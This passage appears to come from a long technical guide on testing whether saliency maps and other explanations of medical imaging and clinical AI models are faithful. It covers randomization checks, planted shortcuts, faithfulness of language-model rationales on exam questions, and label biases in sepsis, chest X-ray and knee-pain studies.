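The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the scores when they compared maps. After they randomized several blocks of the network, the outline of a bird was still visible because the method multiplies gradients by the input. But many scores had changed sign, so the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero for signed scores, though it stayed high for absolute values. An evaluator should therefore process the maps the same way for this test as for the agreement score.

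The most direct control is to recompute the agreement score itself with the randomized network. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) did this for pneumonia in *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, using boxes marked on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM's Dice score fell considerably, but the scores of three other methods did not fall significantly: plain gradients, a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, and XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients but scores whole regions. The same three also kept most of their agreement after the researchers flipped labels at random and retrained the network. Agreement that remains after these changes can't have come from what the network learned about pneumonia.

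The group's larger study, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods. XRAI matched the labels best, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.224 for collapsed lungs and 0.519 for pneumonia. It was the only method that significantly beat the average of the training and validation labels, which scored 0.142 and 0.465.

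The researchers then randomized the network and measured how similar the new maps were to the originals, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. A method passed if its new and original maps were less similar than its maps of two different X-rays usually are. Five of the eight methods failed for collapsed lungs and two failed for pneumonia. XRAI, whose maps matched the labels best, failed for both conditions.

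Yet XRAI's agreement with the labels was significantly higher for the trained network than for a random one, so at least some of the match depended on training. On pneumonia, by contrast, guided backpropagation's maps changed enough to pass, but they matched the boxes no better with a trained network than with a random one. Evaluators should report both the similarity of the maps and the change in agreement, because a map can change a lot and still match the clinicians' labels equally well.

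Failing a randomization test doesn't always mean that a method ignores the model. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a random network may respond to it too. Similar maps could then be correct for both networks. When they trained a network to recognise whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. In another task, each image combined two photographs, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object from that photograph, such as an espresso rather than a baboon. An enlarged heart on a chest X-ray presents a similar problem to the digit, because it is both a prominent object and the correct answer.

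Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) add two objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, randomizing only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so if the lower layers do not respond to a plain background, a faithful map will leave it blank both before and after randomization. Many networks also have connections that carry the signal past a layer, so randomizing that layer may barely change the output. Second, a map of pure noise does extremely well on these checks because it never resembles the previous map.

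Noise is less of a problem when the evaluator also measures agreement, since noise won't match the clinicians' outlines. But the randomization test is still a poor way to rank methods. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient-based methods on this test, but substantially better when the researchers blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the model's output.

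### Altering the marked features

The second test checks whether the features an explanation ranks highly affect the output. The evaluator hides the highest-ranked pixels, measurements or words, reruns the model, and compares the change in output with the change from hiding an equal amount of other input. Edin and colleagues' comprehensiveness score for medical notes is a version of this test.

The test should record the change in the score that the attribution explains. Wang and Wang show that accuracy can be misleading even for a linear model, because it also depends on the scores for the other classes. They add that the test suits only methods that divide the output among the features. A gradient instead measures sensitivity, and the output may be very sensitive to a measurement that is close to zero, even though setting that measurement to zero changes the output little.

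A bigger problem is that hiding part of an image creates an input unlike anything in the training data. Wang and Wang blacked out pixels in ordinary photographs, either in the order Grad-CAM ranked them or at random. At first, blacking out random pixels lowered the network's score faster, so by this test a random ranking would be a better explanation than Grad-CAM.

The pattern of the hidden pixels explains much of this. Grad-CAM marks solid regions, whereas random pixels are scattered. To separate the effects of location and pattern, Wang and Wang blacked out a random selection of pixels within Grad-CAM's top region, for example 9,000 of the top 12,000. This lowered the score faster than blacking out either a solid Grad-CAM region or random pixels from the whole image. Location therefore matters, but scattering the pixels also lowers the score, which unfairly favors methods that mark isolated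 pixels. A fairer control is to move the mask to another part of the same image, keeping its shape and size.

The result also depends on the value that replaces the removed pixels. Blacking out an area of fluid on an X-ray might remove the sign of disease or leave a hole that no patient could have. Wang and Wang write that no replacement has been shown to be truly uninformative. Some researchers retrain the network on the altered images so that the images are no longer unfamiliar to it, but this tests a new network rather than the one a hospital would use.

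Realistic changes are better, such as DeGrave and colleagues' marker swaps, which left each X-ray with a marker of a kind the network had encountered in training. For models that use test results, the evaluator can hide a real result and later restore it. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) did this for a model that predicted who would develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months, using data from 307 people with mild cognitive impairment and a complete set of results. Kamalov hid the results of every combination of four costly types of test, filled the gaps in five ways, and then restored the real values to measure how the prediction changed.

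Between 12% and 23% of the total attribution weight went to tests the model had not received, and between 28% and 45% when all four were missing. Kamalov calls this "phantom attribution" and treats it as unfaithful. The filled-in values do enter the calculation, so the attribution may be true of the model, but it is misleading because a clinician will assume it refers to the patient's own result.

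A model may use a marked feature even if removing that feature alone doesn't change the output. Suppose a model scores each lung for pneumonia and outputs the larger score, and both lungs score 0.9. Hiding the opacity in either lung alone leaves the output at 0.9, but hiding both lowers it. Evaluators should therefore alter the marked features together as well as one at a time.

### Planting a feature

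In the ECG study, the differences in agreement had to come from the explanation methods, but Gumpfer and colleagues could not tell which methods were right. An evaluator can find out by training a network to rely on a known feature.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used hand X-rays, from which a network estimates bone age, and knee X-rays, from which it grades arthritis. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added a hospital's tag to every training image of a child who had not reached puberty. They repeated the experiment with a striped pattern and with a blurred background.

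Planting a tag does not guarantee that the network uses it. To check, the researchers added the tag to untagged images that the network had not assigned to the tagged class, then counted how many switched to that class. They considered a network to rely on the tag if more than 85% of the images switched. For comparison, they also used networks for which fewer than 10% switched for each of the planted features.

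The table shows how closely the maps of tagged images resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag, as measured by SSIM. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

| Method | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Knees, network uses tag | Knees, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
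| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

All four methods marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also marked it considerably when the network did not. On knee images, SmoothGrad marked it almost equally in both cases. Guided backpropagation found the tag best but also raised the strongest false alarms. So a heat map that highlights a hospital tag does not prove that the network is using a shortcut. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

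Developers often don't know which shortcut to look for, and the images they inspect may not contain it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing maps of untagged images from networks that relied on the tag and networks that did not. For three of the methods, the SSIM was between 0.32 and 0.39, so the maps did differ. But such a difference is hard to recognise as a warning, because maps can also differ between networks trained in the same way. In the study of collapsed lungs by Arun's group, SmoothGrad maps from two such networks had an SSIM of only 0.18. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, by contrast, that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts.

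Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds. When the classifier relied on a shortcut they hadn't been told about, the median rating was 3 out of 5 with each type of explanation and 4 with no explanation. The explanations may have made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. Among people who had been warned about possible shortcuts, only those who used a method called TCAV rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines in advance, such as the tag.

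The results may be better when the explanation is part of the model's design. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes such a model, trained on chest X-rays after the researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to images of enlarged hearts. The model's overall explanation for an enlarged heart clearly showed the text. Its explanation for oedema also showed the text faintly, although the researchers had not added it to that class. They suggest this happened because the two conditions are related. This success doesn't carry over to Grad-CAM or other methods applied after training, and the researchers already knew what text to look for.

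A planted feature can be invisible. Wang and Wang started with an untrained network that classified 0.1% of photographs correctly, and made tiny changes to each photograph to raise the score of the correct class. The network then classified 99.96% correctly, although it had never learned what any object looks like. Its Grad-CAM maps marked the objects much less neatly than a trained network's maps did. Those maps would score badly on a measure of agreement, but neat outlines of the objects would have been a doubtful account of how an untrained network classified the photographs.

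Planting a feature tests the method on a new network, so the result may not hold for the hospital's own network. Planted tags are also simpler than many natural shortcuts. A method that finds a tag in a corner may miss a shortcut spread over the whole image, such as the effect of the scanner type. A good test uses several kinds of planted feature, at least one of them subtle, and always includes networks that ignore them.

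### Simulated mammograms

Synthetic images also remove uncertainty about where the disease is. In a demonstration with 150 simulated mammograms, Lago and colleagues used a detector trained on fatty breasts containing lesions with a radius of 7 millimetres. In fatty breasts, it perfectly separated images with lesions from those without, but it did worse as the tissue became denser. They tested it on lesions with a radius of 5 millimetres so that it would make some mistakes.

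Researchers first changed the simulated radiation dose and rotated the images. The heat maps varied noticeably even where the detector's accuracy remained stable. To test fidelity, they randomized layers of the network and, separately, hid the part of each image that the heat map marked as hottest. The detector's accuracy fell when they hid the regions marked by Ablation CAM, but stayed largely unchanged when they hid those marked by Eigen CAM. This is good evidence that Ablation CAM more often marked something the detector needed.

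One of their examples of high fidelity is less convincing. Hiding the hottest region changed the heat map a great deal but left the prediction the same. The new map shows that the method responds to changes in the image, but an edge detector would too. Since the prediction did not change, the hidden region may not have been necessary for it.

Knowing the exact position of a lesion doesn't show what the detector used to find it. The detector could have relied on the lesion's edge, the surrounding tissue, or a trace that the software leaves wherever it inserts a lesion. A heat map centred on the lesion would match the label in all three cases, even though the software's trace is a shortcut that exists only in the simulation.

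Software that can generate the same breast with and without a lesion allows a stronger test. If the two images differ only in the lesion, the lesion must have caused any change in the detector's output. The evaluator can then vary the lesion's size, brightness and edge separately to see which of them affect the output. But the result applies to simulated breasts, and a detector may rely on other features in real ones.

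Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs show the network's reasons more clearly than a known position does, because only one photograph in each pair determines the label and a network can be accurate only by using that one. A medical version could place two simulated findings in each image and let only one determine the diagnosis. A method that highlights both equally would fail, although it might score well against a radiologist's outlines of everything abnormal.

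### Features that cancel noise

An explanation can pass every test and still mark something that no clinician would. The model described earlier, which subtracts the background brightness of a scan, is an example. Let s be 1 if the patient has a lesion and 0 otherwise, and let b be the background brightness, which varies between patients and is unrelated to the disease. The model receives two measurements, the brightness at the site of the lesion and the brightness elsewhere:

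$$x_1 = s + b, \qquad x_2 = b$$

The best model is simply

$$f = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

The weights are 1 and −1, so the background affects the model's output as much as the lesion site does. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it removes unwanted variation from another measurement. Suppose half of the patients have a lesion and b has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The correlation with the disease is then about 0.24 for x₁ and 1 for x₁ − x₂.

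A patient with a lesion measures 9 at the lesion site and 8 in the background, so the model's output is 9 − 8 = 1. With the average patient (5.5 and 5) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns 3.5 to the lesion site and −3 to the background. These add up to 0.5, the difference between this patient's output and the average patient's. If the evaluator replaces the background measurement with its average of 5, the output rises from 1 to 4, which confirms that the model uses the background measurement.

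An evaluator can distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut by checking whether the feature predicts the diagnostic label on its own, as a hospital's marker can but the background brightness here cannot. Removing a suppressor would make the model worse for no clinical benefit. However, if another hospital's scanner records the background differently from the lesion site, subtracting the background will no longer cancel the noise.

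### Explanations written by language models

When a language model cites a patient's symptoms as reasons for its answer, an evaluator can remove them from the question and check whether the answer changes. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six models this way on 150 questions from a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam. Each model chose an answer and listed the clinical concepts behind it. The researchers removed one concept at a time and counted it as a cause if the model then chose a different answer.

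Only 23.3% of the cited concepts met this standard. The figure was 19.2% for the 156 symptom concepts and 31.8% for the 170 anatomy concepts. Bolla and colleagues conclude that clinicians should be cautious about explanations that rely on symptoms.

The test can underestimate how many concepts a model used. Exam questions usually contain several clues that point to the same diagnosis, so removing one may not change the answer, just as hiding one of two opacities did not change the pneumonia score.

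Counting the answers that change when a concept is removed can also overestimate how often a model relies on that concept, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time it is asked. When Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times, OpenBioLLM gave its most common answer in about 73% of runs on average. If its answers varied as much when a concept was removed, roughly 27% would have changed by chance, which is close to its score of 28%. MedGemma gave its most common answer in 96% of runs, so chance would account for only about 4 percentage points of its 23% score.

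The researchers' worked example raises a similar doubt. In the case of a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, they count DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive parathyroid as genuine causes. The case summary mentions neither condition, although one of the answer options is a low level of parathyroid hormone. The model inferred both, so it is unclear what the researchers could have removed from the description of the patient.

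Random changes could also explain the study's most surprising result, that cited concepts passed the test more often when the answer was wrong (39.8%) than when it was right (21.2%). A model's wrong answers are probably less stable than its right ones, and so more likely to change no matter what the researchers remove. Bolla and colleagues instead suggest that models reach many right answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

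Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, dealt with this by collecting 50 responses to each version of a question. They used 30 questions from the same benchmark and had GPT-4o remove one concept at a time. They measured a concept's influence by how far the distribution of answers shifted:

$$\text{influence} = \sum_y P_{\text{removed}}(y)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{removed}}(y)}{P_{\text{original}}(y)}$$

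Here y ranges over the possible answers. If there are two answers and removing a concept lowers the favourite answer's share from 90% to 60%, the influence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31. The researchers also recorded how often the model's explanations implied that each concept mattered. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between this rate and the measured influence, estimated with a statistical model that pools information across questions.

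GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 (90% interval 0.18 to 0.77), GPT-4o 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59). The intervals overlap widely, so the study doesn't establish which model was the most faithful. All three are more than two years old, and the figures may not apply to current models.

One question concerns a 19-year-old woman with signs of anorexia who collapsed at cheerleading practice and refused treatment. The concept that most influenced Claude's answer was her mental state on arrival (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an influence of only 0.07. A doctor would probably find those explanations plausible, because vital signs matter in such a case. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes when altering the questions, and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated.

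A language model may also describe the attributions of a separate prediction model, as in Kamalov's dementia study, where four language models wrote 51,200 reports for clinicians. Without special instructions, the open-weight models acknowledged missing tests in 48% of cases, and naming the missing tests in the prompt raised this to 88%. But statements about whether obtaining a missing test would change the prediction were correct in only 27% to 41% of cases. Checking these statements against the prediction model and having the language model correct its errors raised accuracy to 69% for the open-weight models and 99.9% for a proprietary one. Developers can automate this check for any testable claim a report makes about the prediction model.

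### What to do with the results

An explanation method passes these tests if its agreement with clinicians falls sharply after randomization, if altering the features it marks changes the output more than altering comparable features does, and if it marks planted features in networks that use them but not in networks that ignore them. When the results conflict, tests that realistically alter the actual model's inputs deserve the most weight, because tests with planted features or synthetic data are usually run on a different model.

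| | The explanation passes the tests | The explanation fails the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Report both results, and use the explanation to audit the model. Check for shortcuts inside the marked region, such as a chest drain. | Do not show the explanation to clinicians as the model's reason, or cite the agreement as evidence about the model. Try another method. |
| **Low agreement** | Investigate the marked feature. If it predicts the label on its own, ask clinicians whether it is a valid sign they left out or a shortcut. If it does not, check whether it cancels noise. | Discard the explanation and draw no conclusion about the model. Alter clinical signs and suspected shortcuts directly to find out what the model uses. |

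## Finding biases that labels and model share

An explanation can be faithful to a model and match everything clinicians marked, even though the model misses a large share of the people who have the disease. This happens when the model and the clinicians miss the same people, often because the model learned from the clinicians' diagnoses. Comparing the explanation with the clinicians' labels cannot reveal this shared bias.

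In a hypothetical example, a later test confirms a disease in 100 patients. The scans of 70 patients show the classic sign, and the scans of the other 30 show a different sign that clinicians do not recognise. The clinicians diagnose the 70 and consider the 30 healthy. A model trained on these diagnoses learns to use the classic sign, and a faithful heat map highlights it.

| | Men | Women | All |
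|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Classic sign: clinicians and model say "disease" | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Other sign: clinicians and model say "healthy" | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Agreement between heat maps and clinicians' outlines | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of sick patients the model finds | 90% | 50% | 70% |

Clinicians don't outline a finding in someone they consider healthy, so the agreement score leaves out the 30 missed patients. The heat maps would also pass faithfulness tests, because removing the classic sign from a scan changes the model's output. The model appears to find every sick patient when measured against the clinicians' diagnoses, and only the later test shows that it misses half of the women.

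### Labels computed from the model's inputs

Sepsis is a dysregulated response to infection that can cause organ failure and death. No test confirms it, as *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance* points out, so researchers often compute the diagnostic label from hospital records. The current consensus definition, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected infection and, for patients with no earlier organ problems, a SOFA score of at least 2. SOFA gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points. The liver's points depend only on bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood when the liver fails.

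A model that receives these measurements can predict the label by relearning the rule. Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction*, compare this to testing the law of the lever on a seesaw, which requires knowing the weights of the people sitting on it. Weighing them with a beam balance, which works by the same law, assumes what the test is supposed to show, while a spring scale would avoid this circularity.

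Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, show how little a model may learn from computed labels. Their neural network received 43 measurements from intensive care patients, including bilirubin, and predicted the liver's SOFA points with 97% accuracy. When they withheld bilirubin from the trained network, it predicted 0 points in 99.7% of cases. Its accuracy fell to 76.3%, about what it would achieve by always predicting 0, because it had not learned to use any other sign of liver failure.

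A faithful attribution for this network would give bilirubin almost all the credit, and a liver specialist would probably rank bilirubin first too. A hospital could not tell from this agreement that the network fails without a bilirubin test. Agreement is equally uninformative if the model's diagnostic labels come from SOFA and an evaluator also uses SOFA to decide which measurements are relevant.

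Hagmann and colleagues propose detecting the problem with a generalized additive model, which predicts the label by adding up a separate curve for each measurement. They look for the smallest set of measurements that reproduces the label almost exactly, then check whether the curves for all other measurements become flat once that set is included. For the liver points, the fit was 100% with bilirubin and 26% without it, and the bilirubin curve had steps at the rule's cut-offs.

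An evaluator can run the same procedure on a finished model's predictions, without access to its training data. For the neural network, the fit was 99% with bilirubin and 40% without it.

The procedure can miss part of a definition. For Sepsis-3, it identified suspected infection but not the SOFA score. In these data, only 522 of 28,122 observations with an infection had a SOFA score below 2, so infection alone gave the right label about 98% of the time.

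Suspected infection reflects a doctor's decision, because researchers infer it from orders for antibiotics and blood cultures. A model that receives this feature learns mostly whether doctors already suspect sepsis. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) similarly warns that if clinicians' early hypotheses appear in the record, a model may predict the final diagnosis by confirming them.

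### Doctors' judgements in place of the rule

Schamoni and colleagues replaced the rule with the opinions of senior intensivists at a hospital in Mannheim, Germany. Every afternoon, the intensivist on duty recorded whether each patient in a 22-bed unit had sepsis. The first analysis covered 620 patients, 200 of whom developed sepsis on their second day in the unit or later. Compared day by day, the intensivists' labels and the computed Sepsis-3 labels had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.34.

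Lindner, Schamoni and colleagues (2022), in *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions*, extended the comparison to 761 complete stays. The two kinds of label matched fairly well on which patients had sepsis at some point. Sepsis-3 identified 67.2% of the stays in which an intensivist had diagnosed sepsis, and excluded 93.6% of the others.

The match was much worse on timing. Lindner and colleagues counted a detection as timely if it came within the 24 hours before the intensivist's first diagnosis. Sepsis-3 and an older definition each detected between 53% and 57% of sepsis cases on time. Among patients who developed sepsis in the unit, whom an early warning system is meant to help, they detected only between 29% and 38% on time.

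A model trained on the intensivists' labels can contradict the official definition of sepsis, which uses the SOFA score. SOFA adds points for high creatinine and low platelets, but in Schamoni and colleagues' linear model, high creatinine lowered the predicted risk of sepsis and high platelets raised it. The model still predicted the intensivists' diagnoses 8 to 12 hours ahead with an AUROC of about 0.81.

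The intensivists' labels avoid circularity in one sense, because no formula computes them from the model's inputs. But the intensivists see many of the same measurements that the model uses. In *Clinical expert-assigned ground truth for sepsis diagnosis in the Intensive Care Unit*, Holke, Hahn and colleagues (2024) used the unit's labels for 1,418 patients and reached an AUROC of 0.80. Their five statistically significant predictors included body temperature, C-reactive protein and procalcitonin, all of which doctors check when they suspect an infection.

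These measurements may predict sepsis, or they may predict that a doctor will diagnose it. Intensivists would probably name them when asked which measurements matter, so a faithful explanation of the model would match their answers in either case. Validation against the questionnaire is therefore still circular, but the circularity comes from the habits of a group of doctors instead of a written rule. This is an improvement, because evaluators can compare these doctors' judgements with those of other doctors.

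Close agreement among clinicians doesn't show that their judgements are correct. Lindner and colleagues found that pairs of intensivists agreed almost perfectly on whether a patient had sepsis (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94), but they acknowledge that this may overstate the intensivists' reliability because they worked in the same unit. In interviews, four of six intensivists said that the survey had led to more regular discussion of patients at shift changes, and five said that it had influenced their own evaluations and treatment decisions. The intensivists agreed only slightly on whether an infection was suspected, although the definition of sepsis depends on it.

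The two papers also differ on what the intensivists were told. Schamoni and colleagues say they told them not to follow the guidelines strictly, while Lindner and colleagues say they gave no instructions. An instruction to depart from the guidelines could by itself lower the intensivists' agreement with the computed labels.

*Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, a 2021 review, adds that a questionnaire can't guarantee a coherent definition of sepsis. The questionnaire also provides one label a day, whereas computed labels are usually hourly.

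### Under-diagnosis in the training labels

Even with a sound definition, doctors may diagnose a disease less often in some groups of patients than in others. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied models trained on three public collections totalling 707,626 chest X-rays. They measured how often a model reported "no finding" for patients whose diagnostic labels listed a disease.

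In the MIMIC-CXR collection, this under-diagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and people insured through Medicaid, a US programme for people with low incomes. Patients in two of these groups often had even higher rates. In ChestX-ray14, by contrast, the rates were highest among men and patients over 80, although the estimate for the over-80s is based on very few images.

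Groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the models selectively under-diagnose these groups, since random errors would raise both rates. But they used a single decision threshold for everyone. If sick patients in one group have milder disease on average, the model's scores for them will be lower, and that threshold will produce more missed disease and fewer false alarms even if the labels are perfect. The pattern is evidence of unequal performance, but it doesn't show that biased labels caused the inequality.

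The researchers argue that the labels probably contain bias, because other studies have found that doctors under-diagnose some of the same groups. They did not measure errors in the labels. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and they point out that its accuracy for different groups was unknown, so it is another possible source of bias.

If the labels omit disease, the measured under-diagnosis rates are probably too low. Suppose 100 women have a disease, the labels record it in 80, and the model misses 20 of those 80. The measured rate is 25%. If the model also misses the 20 unrecorded cases, the true rate is 40%, but the evaluation counts those 20 as healthy women whom the model classified correctly.

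Newer models have similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tests a model that combines images with text. On MIMIC X-rays, the model's under-diagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points. This comparison also treats the existing labels as correct.

### Signs missing from the grading scale

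Clinicians can also apply a standard evenly and still miss disease because the standard leaves something out. The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis* covers a 2021 study of this problem. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from the 1950s and came from work on white British populations.

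The study used data from 4,172 American patients who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' knee pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for only 9% of it. The rest could have come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage that the grades do not measure.

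To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers trained a neural network to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray. They trained and tuned it on 25,049 X-rays and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from other patients. Adjusting for the network's prediction reduced the racial gap by 43%, to 6.1 points. The prediction also accounted for more of the gap between income groups than the grades did (32%, compared with 16%), and more of the gap between education groups (30%, compared with 8%).

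A network trained only to reproduce the grades would probably have explained little more of the gap than the grades did. Its heat maps might have closely matched radiologists' outlines of bone spurs and narrowed joints, and nobody would have had a reason to look for anything else.

Besides patients' reports, a network needs training examples from the patients in whom the unrecognised signs occur. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the grades did. With equally large but diverse training sets, it reduced the gap 4.9 times as much on average.

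The researchers could not identify those signs. The standard radiographic features accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's score, and the rest remained unexplained. The researchers' heat map shows where the network is sensitive but not which pattern it uses. An outside expert quoted by The Science Writer suspects early hardening of the bone just below the cartilage, but nobody has confirmed this. The network accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain, and the grades for 10%.

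### Features nobody can mark

Relevance labels can include only features that clinicians can see. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task radiologists generally consider impossible. On data from outside the training collections, the networks' AUROCs were 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms.

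The researchers found no simple explanation. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and combining age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. The information was also spread across the image. In most cases, one ninth of a chest X-ray was enough for nearly the same performance as the whole image. Hiding the regions that heat maps marked made the predictions worse, but the AUROC stayed at 0.67 or above.

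A model trained on labels that under-record disease in Black patients could learn to give those patients lower scores, using whatever in the image reveals their race. Since that information is spread throughout the image, a heat map might still fall inside a radiologist's outline, and the agreement score would look normal.

Gichoya and colleagues did not show that any diagnostic model does this. They trained their networks to predict race, and a diagnostic network trained on the same images may not use the same information. The possibility that one does is still a reason to compare error rates between groups, whatever the heat maps look like.

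A later study of heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, found a weaker effect. Its models predicted age and sex accurately from videos, including videos from another institution. They predicted race less accurately, and their performance on race did not carry over well between institutions. The experiments suggest that the models inferred race from characteristics that happened to differ between the racial groups. The X-ray results may therefore not hold for every type of scan.

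### Relevance labels used twice

Developers sometimes use clinicians' relevance labels to train a model, as they did with the coding models trained on marked evidence. If the same clinicians then supply the test labels, a high score may show only that the model has learned their habits. Testing on new patients doesn't solve this, because the clinicians label every case with the same habits.

Suppose a radiologist outlines the opacity in each pneumonia X-ray but always leaves out the fluid beside it. A developer penalises the model for using anything outside the outlines, so it learns not to use the fluid, even where the fluid would help to identify the disease. The radiologist's outlines for new patients also leave out the fluid, so the model's explanations now agree with them better.

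Using labels to choose an explanation method, a threshold or one of several trained models is a milder form of reuse, so the reported result should be calculated with labels from other clinicians.

*Healthsheet* (2022), a questionnaire for documenting health datasets, is a good starting point for tracing where labels come from. It covers who labelled the data, how many people labelled each case, which guidelines they followed and what proportion of cases have a gold-standard label, such as a biopsy result. For computed labels, it also covers the definition and features the developers used. An evaluator can answer these questions separately for the diagnostic labels and the relevance labels. If the same people, software or rule appear in both sets of answers, the two kinds of label are not independent.

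### Checking against outcomes

The most direct check compares the model with an outcome that doesn't depend on a clinician's judgement. In the invented example, the later test reveals the 30 missed patients only if people whom clinicians considered healthy also take it. But doctors usually order a biopsy because they already suspect disease. If only the 70 diagnosed patients take the test, it confirms all 70 diagnoses and the model still appears to miss nobody.

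To find patients whom both the model and the clinicians missed, the evaluator can test a random sample of those whom both considered healthy. Suppose the example also includes 900 people without the disease, so that 930 patients have a negative result from both. Testing 93 of them at random would find three of the 30 missed patients on average, with about a 4% chance of finding none. Multiplying the number found by ten gives a rough estimate of the total missed. If the test is invasive, the evaluator may have to follow these patients over time instead.

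Hospitals record later events such as death for almost everyone, but these events have many causes and depend on treatment. In Lindner and colleagues' study, 19.5% of patients whose worst diagnosis was SIRS (inflammation of the whole body without diagnosed sepsis) died in intensive care, compared with 5.9% of patients whose sepsis never progressed to septic shock. The high death rate for SIRS was concentrated among neurosurgical patients, and the researchers note that a brain haemorrhage can cause both inflammation and death. Someone who used death to check the sepsis labels might wrongly conclude that the intensivists had missed sepsis in these patients.

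Patients' own reports can reveal problems that doctors' standards leave out, as in the knee study, but not a disease that has no symptoms yet. Pain scores also reflect causes outside the knee. Whichever outcome the evaluator uses, it shows that the model misses patients but not which sign the model overlooks, so specialists have to look for the sign by comparing the missed patients' scans with those of healthy people.

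### Other labellers, patient groups and disagreements

Clinicians from another institution, who did not write the diagnostic labels, can reveal local diagnostic habits. They should label all the cases, including those the original clinicians considered healthy. Suppose they recognise the other sign in 20 of the 30 missed patients. They would then mark 90 patients as having the disease, and the heat maps would match their outlines in 70 of them. If the other 20 count as mismatches, agreement falls from 100% to 78%.

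If the new labellers learned from the same textbooks, they will overlook the same 30 patients and agreement will stay at 100%. Having radiologists at a second hospital grade the knees on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale would not have revealed what those grades leave out. It helps to include clinicians who trained elsewhere or who specialise in the groups the original clinicians may have under-diagnosed.

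Measuring agreement separately for each patient group can show that a model relies on a visible shortcut more often in one group than another. It can't reveal disease that clinicians never labeled, which is why agreement in the example is 100% for both men and women. The evaluator should therefore also use an independent outcome to calculate the share of sick patients the model finds in each group.

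When a group is small, the share of its confirmed cases that the model finds is very uncertain. If only ten women have a confirmed disease and the model finds five, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%. The data may also not record which group each patient belongs to. Of the three X-ray collections that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used, only MIMIC-CXR recorded race and insurance, and not for every image.

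Another check is to review the cases in which the model's prediction differs from the diagnostic label. Clinicians should reread these cases without knowing which answer came from the model, because otherwise they may defend the original diagnosis. The review takes little work because it covers only a small part of the data, and it can find mistakes in the labels or the model's predictions.

Reviewing disagreements finds nothing in the invented example, because the model and the clinicians give the same answer for every patient. A second model, trained on the later test, could disagree with the clinicians about some of the 30 missed patients and flag them for review. The reviewers should also see some cases in which everyone agreed, so that they don't learn to expect an error.

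### A new sign or a shortcut

Low agreement may mean that a model has discovered something clinicians don't know. Scoring it against their labels would then penalise the discovery. The knee study shows this is a real possibility, but disagreement alone doesn't show whether a model has made a discovery or learned a shortcut.

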